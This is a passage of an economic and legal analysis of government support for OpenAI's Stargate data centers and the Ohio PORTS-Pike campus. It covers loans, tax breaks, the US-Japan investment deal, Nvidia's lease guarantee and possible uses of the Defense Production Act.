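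If companies honor the pledge, it is the reverse of a subsidy. A utility would normally spread the cost of a hypothetical $1 billion transmission upgrade across all its customers, so a data center using a fifth of the power would pay $200 million. Under the pledge, it would pay the full $1 billion, or $800 million more. The actual added cost to companies may be much lower, because some states already make large users pay for their own connections and the pledge is not a regulation, as Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* pointed out.

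Paying more for power may also be worthwhile for companies if it helps them get permission to build. OpenAI promised in January 2026, before the pledge existed, to cover the full cost of its power and grid upgrades. It repeated the promise on 5 November and added "financial assurances" to protect other customers if it cancels a project. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, noted that the November announcement came two days after Democrats won Congress on a platform that included curbs on data centers.

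### Federal loans to utilities

The clearest use of federal money near the Stargate sites is a loan of up to $3.26 billion to AEP Texas, which runs power lines in a territory that includes Abilene. The Energy Department closed the loan on 8 July 2026. According to the department's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026), the money will finance about 100 transmission projects across roughly 2,800 miles. The department expects customers to save $685 million over 30 years and lists data centers, factories and oil fields among the users the lines will serve.

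AEP Texas has to repay its $3.26 billion federal loan, so it would be wrong to count that amount as federal spending on Stargate. The benefit is the interest the company saves by borrowing from the government. If the $685 million in customer savings arrives evenly, it comes to about $23 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, those savings are worth $351 million today, about a tenth of the loan.

A much larger federal loan gives a second estimate. In February 2026 the department lent $26.5 billion to two subsidiaries of the utility Southern Company, a deal described in Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. The department expects the loan to save the company more than $300 million a year in interest, or about 1.1 percentage points. With the same reduction, AEP Texas would save $37 million a year, and those savings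 would have a present value of $567 million.

Only a small share of either figure could belong to Abilene. AEP Texas has letters of agreement for up to 41 gigawatts of potential new demand by 2030 (AEP Texas, 2026), most of it from data centers, according to Latitude Media. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts would be 3% of that total. Even if new customers received all of the savings, Abilene's share would be worth $10 million to $17 million, less than 0.1% of the site's cost of more than $31 billion.

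This calculation leaves out any lines that AEP Texas would have built later or not at all without the loan. A regulated utility can usually recover approved costs from its customers, so AEP Texas should have been able to borrow elsewhere at a somewhat higher rate. The loan probably made the work cheaper but is less likely to have made it possible.

A loan can also easily be linked to the wrong project. The Department of Energy lent DTE Gas in Michigan $1.6 billion in June 2026 for gas pipes, while the Saline Township data center will buy electricity from its sister company, DTE Electric. The department's *Learn more about Loans* lists a $5.1 billion package for Alliant Energy, which closed in October and covers Iowa and Wisconsin, but Alliant doesn't serve the Port Washington site.

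Federal credit could become much more important. The lending office has more than $289 billion of authority left, enough to pay for the construction of all seven Stargate sites at Epoch AI's estimated costs. A tally of federal support should exclude unused authority because no money has been lent, but it should include any large loan made for a data center's own power plant.

### Federal tax breaks

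A company normally deducts the cost of a computer from its taxable profits over several years. Under the tax law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, businesses can deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year. Congress had allowed this before but was phasing it out. Without the new law, companies could have deducted only 40% upfront in 2025, 20% in 2026 and nothing extra from 2027. Most of the cost of a building doesn't qualify.

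The deduction lets a company pay the same tax later. To see what that is worth, suppose Oracle buys $10 billion of computers, pays federal tax at 21% and values future money at a discount rate of 8%. If it deducted $2 billion in each of five years, starting now, it would save $420 million in tax each year:

value of five deductions = $420 million × (1 + 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴) = $1.81 billion

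value of one immediate deduction = 21% × $10 billion = $2.10 billion

gain = $2.10 billion − $1.81 billion = $289 million

The official schedule for computers is slightly less even. It covers six tax years and allows more than half of the deductions in the first two, which reduces the gain to about $260 million, or 2.6% of the price. Compared with what the old law would have allowed in 2026, the gain is $208 million. At a discount rate of 4%, the gain on the official schedule would be $140 million, so a company that has to borrow at high rates benefits most.

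At the seven sites, the tax gain goes to the owner of the computers, usually Oracle. OpenAI benefits only if Oracle passes some of it on through lower prices. Oracle also needs enough taxable profit to use the deductions, or it has to carry them forward, which shrinks the gain. If Oracle could use all of them at once, the $135 billion of hardware in its OpenAI contract would produce a gain of about $3.5 billion. The same rule is available to Microsoft and Google, and to companies outside the technology industry, such as a trucking company buying trucks.

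In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which covers 35% of the cost of qualifying chip factories. A credit is worth far more than an earlier deduction because it directly reduces the tax bill. On $10 billion of eligible equipment, a company would receive $3.5 billion and lose deductions worth about $0.7 billion, for a net gain of about $2.8 billion.

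The request appears to have failed. The credit still applies to plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and construction must begin by the end of 2026, a deadline Congress set in the 2022 CHIPS Act. If Congress had agreed and the credit had covered the computers inside data centers, the government would have paid for more than a quarter of the industry's hardware. That would have been a substantial benefit, although OpenAI's rivals could have claimed it just as easily.

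Tariff exemptions are harder to value. In April 2025, Trump exempted computers and chips from his new tariffs on individual countries. In January 2026, he put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those imported for American data centers. That tariff was narrow and probably wouldn't have applied to the newer Nvidia chips at Abilene even without the exemption. A broad 25% tariff would add $2.5 billion to the cost of $10 billion of imported chips.

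The government would give up revenue if it exempted data centers from a new chip tariff that everyone else paid, but the exempt companies would be no better off than in 2024. The comparison with 2024 is better for judging mobilization, because imposing a tariff and then exempting someone from it doesn't move any resources toward AI. Trump's 2025 tariffs on steel and aluminum also made data center buildings more expensive.

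### What states and counties gave up

States can offer larger tax breaks because they tax the equipment when a company buys it. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25% sales tax, and Michigan has a similar exemption from its 6% tax. The table compares these exemptions with the federal measures for $10 billion of computers. The sales tax and tariff amounts are not adjusted for the extra income tax deductions a company would get if it had to pay them.

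| Measure | Government | Value per $10 billion | Did Stargate sites get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full write-off in the first year | Federal | $260 million | Yes, through the computers' owners |
| 35% investment credit | Federal | $2.8 billion | No |
| Exemption from a broad 25% chip tariff | Federal | $2.5 billion | No such tariff in January 2026 |
| Texas sales tax exemption | State | $625 million | Abilene, Shackelford and Milam, if they qualify |
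| Michigan sales tax exemption | State | $600 million | Saline Township, if it qualifies |

The Texas exemption is therefore worth more than twice as much as the federal write-off. At Abilene, where computers probably account for about $21 billion of the cost, the exemption would save the buyer around $1.3 billion.

Abilene's local governments also agreed to waive 85% of their property taxes on the project. For each $10 billion of taxable property, a combined city and county rate of 1% would produce $100 million a year, of which the waiver would save the owner $85 million. Ten years of those savings would be worth $570 million today if the property kept its value. The true figure is lower because computers lose value quickly. Texas doesn't let school districts grant this kind of waiver, so they can still tax the site.

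The most unusual arrangement is in Doña Ana County, whose commissioners approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for the campus in September 2025. Under the bonds, the county takes title to the property and leases it back to the developers so that they don't owe ordinary property tax. The developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over 30 years instead. The county doesn't lend the developers money or promise to repay the bonds.

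That averages $12 million a year. At an effective rate of 1%, the tax on $50 billion of buildings and computers would be $500 million in the first full year, so the discount could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars annually while the computers are new. The arrangement could also mislead anyone applying the ownership test from public records, because the county owns the site on paper but the developers control and finance it.

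Doña Ana County passes the benefit test because its help is large and specific to one project. Abilene probably passes too. Both cases are much weaker on additionality. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed the research on local incentives in 2018 and estimated that they changed between 2% and 25% of companies' decisions about where to locate or expand. Even when an incentive works, the data center might otherwise have been built in another state. In that case, the incentive matters a great deal to the county but adds little or nothing to the country's supply of computing.

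### When help for everyone is still mobilization

Most of the federal help described here is open to any company that meets the conditions, which is a good reason not to credit it to Stargate in particular. Counting the first-year write-off as federal support for OpenAI's program would mean counting it again for Microsoft, Google and everyone else, and readers could mistake one tax rule for a series of government projects. General rules also leave companies to decide whether and what to build. A company that expects to lose money on a data center won't build one to get 2.6% of the hardware cost back.

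A critic could reply that governments often mobilize whole industries. The 1942 order that stopped civilian car production applied to every manufacturer, and few people would call it mere industrial policy. A rule that covers data center commitments of at least $500 million is also formally open to any company, but few can commit that much, so it may help only a small group that officials could easily name. And a takeoff scenario like Davidson's depends on how much computing the leading developers can buy, regardless of which of them receives the help.

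Equal treatment doesn't rule out mobilization, but it means the help should be counted as support for the AI industry rather than for Stargate. The harder question is whether that help has moved resources on a scale the market wouldn't have chosen. If two-thirds of the $670 billion that the largest technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026 goes to equipment, the tax write-off is worth roughly $12 billion to them. If a 1% fall in costs led companies to buy 1% more, the write-off would raise their spending by only about 2%.

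Companies have sometimes responded much more strongly than that. The economists Eric Zwick and James Mahon found in 2017 that earlier versions of the write-off raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10% in the early 2000s and 17% around the financial crisis. A similar response today would add $45 billion to $76 billion a year to spending on AI equipment. But in their data, small firms responded about twice as strongly as large ones, and the write-off is worth less on computers than on equipment normally deducted over longer periods. A tax deduction also doesn't fix AI companies' shortages of power and chips.

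The critic's case could become much stronger on electricity. If power is what limits construction, a federal reform that connected sites a year earlier might add more computing than any of the tax breaks, at no cost to the Treasury. The benefit test would not count this, so a tally should record any gigawatts that federal action brings online early, with a date, in the industry's entry. As of early December 2026, FERC's reforms have not brought any online early.

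## The Ohio campus on federal land

PORTS-Pike has far more government involvement than any of the seven Stargate sites. The Energy Department is leasing land for it, Japan has agreed to fund its power plant, and a trade memorandum puts American officials in charge of the Japanese money. But the land, the power plant and the data center have different owners, and different people stand to lose money on each, so each part needs to be scored separately.

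SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that is also OpenAI's landlord at Milam, plans 17 data center buildings. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) cites a securities filing in which the company puts their combined computing power at 8,024 megawatts, an average of 472 each. Cooling and other overheads probably explain most of the gap between this and the advertised 10 gigawatts. OpenAI (2026) expects to have the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032.

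### How much of the campus is on federal land

The federal land is part of the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a 3,700-acre complex that enriched uranium for the military and later for power plants. A March 2026 Department of Energy fact sheet describes a lease of some of this land to an SB Energy affiliate. SB Energy also agreed to pay for faster cleanup of the site. The fact sheet doesn't include the rent, lease length or cleanup budget.

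The missing rent is unlikely to matter much, because all the land in the complex would be worth only $37 million at the $10,000 an acre assumed for Shackelford. The existing power connections may be the bigger attraction. Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* describes power lines there that can deliver up to 4,860 megawatts, and OpenAI expects the first phase to rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment.

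*A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that the department is already running a multibillion-dollar cleanup that will probably continue into the next decade. SB Energy's cleanup payment may save the government money if it covers work that taxpayers would otherwise have funded, which would make the lease partly a source of federal income. The department gains little if the company is only paying extra to have its own parcels cleaned first.

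Most of the campus will be on private land. Officials broke ground at the federal site in March, but in May SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental agency to build on about 1,016 acres of private land nearby, mostly farmland that it had options to buy. SB Energy acknowledges in its securities filing that a substantial majority of the buildings will be outside the federal property. A county map from November shows only one smaller building inside the old plant's perimeter road and one data center complex elsewhere on federal land, according to WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026). If each of these counts as one of the 17 buildings, about 12% of the buildings will be on federal land.

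SB Energy would owe no property tax on the federal site's land because the Energy Department owns it. That advantage will largely disappear if Pike County adopts its proposed tax deal, which would exempt the private sites too.

### A fast track with delays

On 16 June 2026 the campus gained coverage under FAST-41, a 2015 law that coordinates federal reviews of large infrastructure projects. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) says covered projects are entitled to a comprehensive timetable that the agencies manage on a public website. Coverage doesn't waive environmental law or guarantee approval.

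SB Energy wanted help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit, which it needed because construction would disturb streams and wetlands on the private land. In its application for coverage, *Portsmouth Data Center*, the company wrote that it was not asking the Energy Department for permitting support. The best-known federal favor to the project was therefore mainly for the part on private land.

The review has still run into delays. In July, Ohio's environmental agency reportedly found a related application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species. In late September, the Permitting Council said the Army Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project to avoid a cultural site. Forster (2026) reports in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that the area in the company's state application has shrunk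 by more than half, to under 500 acres. SB Energy says it still plans 10 gigawatts and that the application doesn't cover every part of the campus. In mid-November, the company was beginning to grade land it already had permits for, and it expected to start building the first 800 megawatts by the end of the year.

### How Washington came to direct Japan's money

In July 2025 the United States agreed to a 15% tariff on most Japanese imports instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. In return, Japan pledged up to $550 billion for investments in the United States. The Pike County gas plant was one of the first three projects, announced in February 2026. At $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, it accounts for more than 90% of the money in that first group.

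The governments of Japan and the United States set out the rules in a *Memorandum of Understanding* on 4 September 2025. An investment goes through five steps:

1. A committee chaired by the US Commerce Secretary recommends it, after consulting a second committee with members from both countries.
2. The President selects it.
3. Japan has at least 45 business days to send the money, in dollars, to an account that the Commerce Department specifies.
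4. The United States creates an SPV for the investment and governs it as general partner, the partner that runs a partnership.
5. The SPV divides the available cash between the two governments.

The United States also intends, where feasible, to arrange federal land, water and power for these projects, find buyers for their output, and speed up their permits. PORTS-Pike combines nearly all of these measures.

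Japan may refuse to fund a project "in its sole discretion", but it would then lose some of its income from investments under the deal until the United States had recovered the amount Japan withheld. The President could also raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The United States imported about $150 billion of goods from Japan in 2024, so raising the tariff on all of them from 15% to 25% would add $15 billion a year in duties if trade didn't shrink. The strength of the tariff threat depends partly on the President's legal power to set tariffs, which importers have challenged in court.

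The memorandum is not legally binding, so neither government could sue the other for breaking it, and either can end it by giving notice. Although the US government has strong leverage over Japan's money, it has no legal right to it.

Japan's state lender, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), has agreed to fund the plant. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), dated 29 May, says the bank had to decide before the documents for an environmental review were available, so it made the review a condition to be met later. The exact location of the turbines wasn't final, and the developer had prepared no package of environmental permits. A bank choosing its own projects would normally want these details before agreeing to fund a $33 billion power plant. Their absence is good evidence that the trade deal set the schedule.

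### Who owns the power plant

The public record doesn't establish who will own the plant. The Energy Department's fact sheet says SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build it, while the Commerce Department named SB Energy as operator. The Japanese version of JBIC's report, *中間環境チェックレポート* (2026), describes a project to build, own and operate the plant, but doesn't name the owner. The English version omits "own".

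The memorandum doesn't settle the question either. The United States would govern the SPV that receives the investment's cash, but the memorandum refers to a separate "managing or governing body" for the underlying project. A private company could therefore hold title to the turbines and pass the available cash to the SPV. The two governments could also own the plant jointly. *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reports joint ownership for gas plants that NextEra is building under the same deal, but not for the Ohio plant.

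In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government controlled the campus's electricity and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping decide who would get it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), a Reuters summary whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, adds that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had recently spoken to Lutnick. Reuters couldn't verify the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources.

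The report is plausible because, under the memorandum, the Commerce Secretary chairs the committee and the United States looks for buyers. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was working with the Energy Department on the campus, though its lease is with SB Energy. OpenAI didn't say whether Lutnick had approved it as the tenant. His influence would be weaker over the first 800 megawatts, which can mostly use existing utility equipment. The later phases need new power plants, so whoever allocates their electricity may effectively choose the tenant.

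### Dividing one year's cash

The memorandum gives each government an equal first claim on the cash from an investment, worth a year's interest on Japan's money plus a year's share of the principal. After both have been paid, the United States takes 90% of the rest.

The calculation below assumes that Japan has provided the full $33.3 billion, that the interest rate is 6%, and that the plant will last at least 20 years. The real rate will be a benchmark dollar rate plus a margin that the two governments agree on. For the first full year:

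interest = 6% × $33.3 billion = $2.00 billion

principal = $33.3 billion ÷ 20 = $1.67 billion

first claim of each government = $3.66 billion

If the plant had $9 billion of cash to distribute that year, the governments would divide it as follows, before US taxes on Japan's share.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | $3.66 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Share of the remaining $1.67 billion | $1.51 billion | $0.17 billion |
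| Total | $5.17 billion | $3.83 billion |

The United States would receive more than Japan despite investing no money. It would contribute access to the American market, help with land and permits, and control of the SPV.

The plant is unlikely to have a year this good, because even running at full power every hour, it would need to clear about $112 per megawatt-hour after paying for fuel and operations. Wholesale electricity in the region averaged around $50 per megawatt-hour in 2025, before subtracting the cost of gas, though plants are also paid separately for being available. OpenAI might pay well above the wholesale price, since idle computers cost far more than expensive electricity.

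If the plant had only $5 billion to distribute in a year, each government would get $2.5 billion. Japan would receive its interest and $0.5 billion of principal, and the other $1.16 billion of principal would carry over to later years. The memorandum does not oblige the United States to make up the difference. To pay Japan on schedule in the first year, the plant would have to distribute $7.33 billion, or 22% of its construction cost, because the United States gets a dollar for every dollar that goes to Japan. Paying an ordinary lender on the same interest and repayment terms would take only half that.

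On the same figures, refusing to fund a later project could cost Japan $1.6 billion a year. Its first claim would no longer include interest, and the American claim would shrink by the same amount. Of the $9 billion, each side would first take $1.67 billion, and the 90/10 split would apply to the remaining $5.67 billion. Japan would receive $2.23 billion instead of $3.83 billion. The penalty would last about three years if Japan had refused to fund a $5 billion project and the plant were its only investment under the deal.

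Cheap Japanese credit doesn't necessarily make the data center's electricity cheaper. If the interest rate were 5% instead of 6%, Japan would receive about $270 million less of the $9 billion, and the United States would receive that $270 million instead. OpenAI would benefit only if the officials who control the power chose to sell it for less.

### OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee

The data center is privately financed. SB Energy will build, own and operate it, and OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years. In its application for FAST-41 coverage, SB Energy wrote that it did not expect any federal financing for the data center. It is also paying for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, which it is developing with the utility AEP Ohio.

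OpenAI begins paying rent only as SB Energy finishes capacity. If a missing permit, power line or turbine delays a building, SB Energy and its lenders cover the cost in the meantime. Under the lease, SB Energy therefore bears most of the construction risk, while OpenAI bears the demand risk because it has to pay for finished buildings even if it no longer needs them.

Nvidia has agreed to cover much of the loss if OpenAI can't pay. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes this support for the first 4.25 gigawatts and an option to extend it to the remaining 3.75. Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and become the site's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment.

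Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains the guarantee using Nvidia's securities filing. The guarantee applies if OpenAI misses its rent or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease. SB Energy would then look for a new tenant or sell the property, and if the proceeds fell below a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia would generally pay the difference. For example, if the minimum for a building were $10 billion and a new lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but Nvidia might recover little if OpenAI were insolvent.

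Nvidia's payments under the guarantee are capped at $105 billion. At Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost of everything except computing hardware, $14 billion per gigawatt, the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $60 billion. The cap is much higher, possibly because it reflects the value of 20 years of rent rather than construction costs. If demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia's customers would be in trouble at the same time as OpenAI, so the guarantee is weakest when SB Energy's lenders would most need it.

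This is close to the backstop Sarah Friar described in November 2025, except that a chip company is providing it instead of the Treasury. It covers the land, power connections and buildings, but not the chips. In July the Wall Street Journal put the total cost of the campus, including chips, at more than $500 billion. Japan's $33.3 billion would be less than 7% of that.

### Pike County's proposed tax deal

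Pike County's commissioners approved preliminary terms with SB Energy on 18 November 2026. Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, reports that the commissioners had never seen the full document as a board before that meeting. The terms aren't binding, and SB Energy owes nothing until the two sides sign a final agreement. The county held an open house for public comment six days after the approval.

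Under the terms that Pike County (2026) published, each data center building would be exempt from property tax on land and buildings for 15 years. SB Energy would make payments to the county, schools and other local bodies instead. It would pay $120 million by September 2029 whether or not any building was operating, plus about $5.41 million a year for each operating building:

$120 million + (17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million) = $1.5 billion

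The exemption is probably worth more than the payments. At the typical costs Epoch AI reports, a 472-megawatt building and its electrical equipment would cost about $6.6 billion. If a quarter of that counted as taxable property and the effective tax rate were 1%, the building would owe $16.5 million a year in tax. On the same assumptions, the full campus would owe about $4.2 billion over 15 years, so the deal would save SB Energy $2.7 billion. The saving could be much smaller or larger, depending on how the county would value the buildings.

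WKKJ puts the total package for the community at $3 billion to $4 billion. Much of that is a proposed guarantee of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion in local sales tax revenue or equivalent payments, but SB Energy and the state still have to negotiate its conditions. An exemption from the state sales tax could be the project's largest public benefit. The state rate is 5.75%, so an exemption would be worth about $20 billion on the $350 billion of chips that the Journal says OpenAI might buy.

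Pike County's proposed exemption applies to the data center, not the power plant. A tally should therefore list the exemption under the data center, attribute it to Pike County, and mark it as proposed until both sides sign.

### Doubts about the full plan

The gas plant may never reach 9.2 gigawatts. Gearino (2026) reports in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts see more potential pitfalls than promise in the project. The grid operator PJM didn't know about the plant before the administration announced it. PJM told Power Magazine that the project would have to apply for a grid connection like any other, and that the connection studies usually take one to two years.

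Data Center Frontier reports that the developers are starting with a much smaller plant of up to about 2 gigawatts, with construction due to begin in early 2027 and the first units due to run in the third quarter of 2028. The project still needed a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board. At the full plan's average cost per gigawatt, 2 gigawatts would account for about $7 billion of Japan's $33.3 billion.

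That plant and the first 800 megawatts from the existing grid would supply 2.8 gigawatts, a little over a quarter of what the campus needs. The new transmission lines could bring in more, but they also need state approval. According to Data Center Frontier, the long-range plan is still 9.2 gigawatts.

SB Energy's finances are another reason for doubt. The company lost $3.2 billion on $139 million of sales in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. It filed in September to go public. Renaissance Capital's profile of the offering, *SB Energy*, puts the deal size at about $5 billion and lists 8.0 gigawatts of the company's data center capacity as "contracted but not yet under construction". The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* later reported that the sale might slip into 2027. A delay wouldn't mean that lenders had lost interest, particularly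 with Nvidia's guarantee behind the first half of the campus, but OpenAI itself has warned that the development depends on financing, permits and infrastructure that aren't yet in place.

### Scoring the three parts

The table shows the results of the five tests as of early December 2026. The power plant has two columns because Japan is funding it and the United States is directing much of it.

| Test | Land (US) | Power plant (US) | Power plant (Japan) | Data center (US) |
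|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Fail | Fail | Pass if Japan pays as announced | Fail |
| Who bears the loss | Fail | Fail | Pass if Japan pays as announced | Fail |
| Who owns and controls | Partial | Partial, perhaps pass | Fail | Fail |
| Who confers a benefit | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| Who commands | Partial | Partial | Fail | Partial if the Journal is right |

The result on control is partial because the federal government owns the land but not the business on it. The result on benefit is also partial because nobody outside the deal can compare the rent with market rates. The result on command is partial too, because SB Energy accepted the cleanup commitment as a condition of the lease.

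Washington passes neither financial test for the power plant. If the plant failed, Washington would lose expected profits, but Japan would lose the money it had invested. Washington would pass the control test if the SPV turned out to own the plant or set the policy of the company running it. It only partly meets the command test, because Japan can legally refuse and SB Energy volunteered. The benefit to either government is hard to score without knowing the price of the electricity.

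The data center fails the first four federal tests when the land and the power plant are assessed separately. The result of its command test depends on whether Lutnick helped choose the tenant or only met companies that wanted the power. Pike County's deal would pass the benefit test if signed, as Doña Ana County's does.

The case for additionality is strongest for the power plant. Local and federal officials had spent more than a decade preparing and marketing the old uranium site for industry without attracting a project on this scale. JBIC then committed money before the developer had decided where the turbines would go. In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Bill Fehrman, the head of AEP, said that "this type of investment would not be possible" without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and AEP. His statement deserves the same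 caution as the executives' thanks to Trump in January 2025, because it appeared in the government's own press release.

Private investors might well have paid for power plants elsewhere. They are already doing so at Shackelford, and at least three of OpenAI's competitors were interested in the Ohio electricity. Large gas turbines have also been scarce, with manufacturers' order books full for years. If the turbines for Pike County would otherwise have gone to other data centers, Japan's money would move computing capacity to Ohio without adding much to the national total.

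## Finding out who gives the orders

The best evidence of federal command in Pike County is the Commerce Secretary's reported say over who gets the electricity. The seven Stargate sites pass the command test only if a binding government order settled at least one of five decisions: where to build, what to build, whom to buy from, how fast to go and what to do with the finished computers.

### Who made the decisions

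OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank ran the search for sites themselves. In September 2025 they announced five, chosen from more than 300 proposals. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) took the number of proposals as a sign of how aggressively local governments had courted the project. The announcement doesn't explain how the companies ranked the proposals, so they may have chosen partly to please politicians, but there is no sign that an official told them where to build.

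| Decision | Who made it | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank | Competed for them, rezoned land and offered tax breaks |
| Design | The companies, such as OpenAI at Milam and SoftBank at Lordstown | Set environmental and building rules |
| Suppliers | The companies, with Oracle installing Nvidia hardware at Abilene | Put tariffs on some imports |
| Pace | The companies, their lenders and their suppliers | Granted, delayed or paused permits |
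| Use of the computers | OpenAI | Bought some of OpenAI's services and pressed for limits on new models |

Governments had the most influence over pace, but mainly because they could slow a project down. Governor Abbott could hold up the gas engines at Shackelford, but he couldn't have ordered Vantage to build a data center there. The partners wrote in September 2025 that Trump's leadership and policies had helped Stargate advance "more quickly than expected", but they gave no example of such a policy.

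By then, OpenAI was using Abilene to train and run models. In their announcement, the partners mentioned no computing reserved for the government.

### What a legal order would look like

The main American law for commanding industry is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explains its two strongest powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Federal agencies regularly use the first, which lets the President require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's. The second, which is used much less often, lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies accept contracts.

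*Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules sets two levels of priority. DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. Suppose Nvidia can ship 1,000 racks of AI computers in a quarter, and Oracle has ordered 600 for Stargate and Microsoft 400. If the Defense Department placed a DO order for 300, Nvidia would have to fill it first, leaving 700 for Oracle and Microsoft. Stargate could therefore get fewer computers because the government used its authority over Nvidia's deliveries.

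An allocation order could do the opposite by requiring Nvidia to send 800 racks to OpenAI's sites and 200 to everyone else. The government did something similar with metals during the Korean War. Under the Controlled Materials Plan of 1951, officials estimated each quarter how much steel, copper and aluminum the country would have and divided it among federal agencies according to the programs each sponsored. The agencies gave allotments to manufacturers, who passed some on to their suppliers, and civilian producers had to manage with what was left.

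Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property and to fix prices and wages expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. So the plan in *AI 2027* to take data centers from trailing companies would probably have to rely on the power to allocate "facilities". James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War. The main recent exception was for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

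Another part of the Act lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to expand production that national defense requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If officials decided that data centers qualified, this part could be a legal route to the guarantee Sarah Friar described. The guarantee would count toward the payment and loss tests rather than the test of who gives the orders, because a company is free to turn down a loan.

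Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods, though it lapsed in October and November 2025. The latest extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs to 11 December 2026. It was part of a spending bill that became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. That limit may not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, as Trump did for energy on his first day back in office.

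### Where the administration has used the Act

Of the Trump administration's uses of the Act, those involving electricity come closest to data centers. In March 2026 Trump gave the Energy Department authority over priorities and allocations for energy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. On 20 April he signed five findings that allow federal support for grid equipment, gas, coal, oil and other large energy projects. Transport Topics' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act for Energy Projects* listed demand from AI as one reason, alongside the Iran war and the approaching midterm elections.

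These powers could matter a great deal for a site that is short of turbines or transformers. If the Energy Department ordered a manufacturer to deliver turbines to Pike County before another customer, the power plant would pass the command test. But the department had yet to name projects or funding when ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* appeared that month. There is no well-known case of such an order for Ohio or any Stargate site. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress appropriated the year before, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is only a request, and most of the money would go to the military's own supply chains.

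Officials have threatened to use the Act directly against one AI developer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs.

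Rozenshtein thought the outcome of a court case would depend on what the government asked for. If it wanted the same model on different terms, the broad wording of the allocation power might be enough. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, it would be demanding a product the company didn't make, which the Act doesn't clearly allow. He also pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic change its mind.

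The dispute shows that a condition differs from an instruction in what happens if the company refuses. The Pentagon's new contract terms were a condition, because Anthropic could reject them and lose the business. Willfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, so such an order would have been an instruction.

The Pentagon chose the label in the end. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the label ended Anthropic's military contracts and required all defense contractors to stop using its models. This penalty is harsher than losing a contract, but it isn't an order to supply anything.

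None of this was about building computers, and Anthropic isn't part of Stargate. But OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems within hours of the label. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Altman had begun his own talks with the department the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. He had also argued against labeling Anthropic. He may have seen a business opportunity, feared the consequences of refusing, or both. For the command test, the deal is weak evidence about how OpenAI's models are used and no evidence about Stargate's construction.

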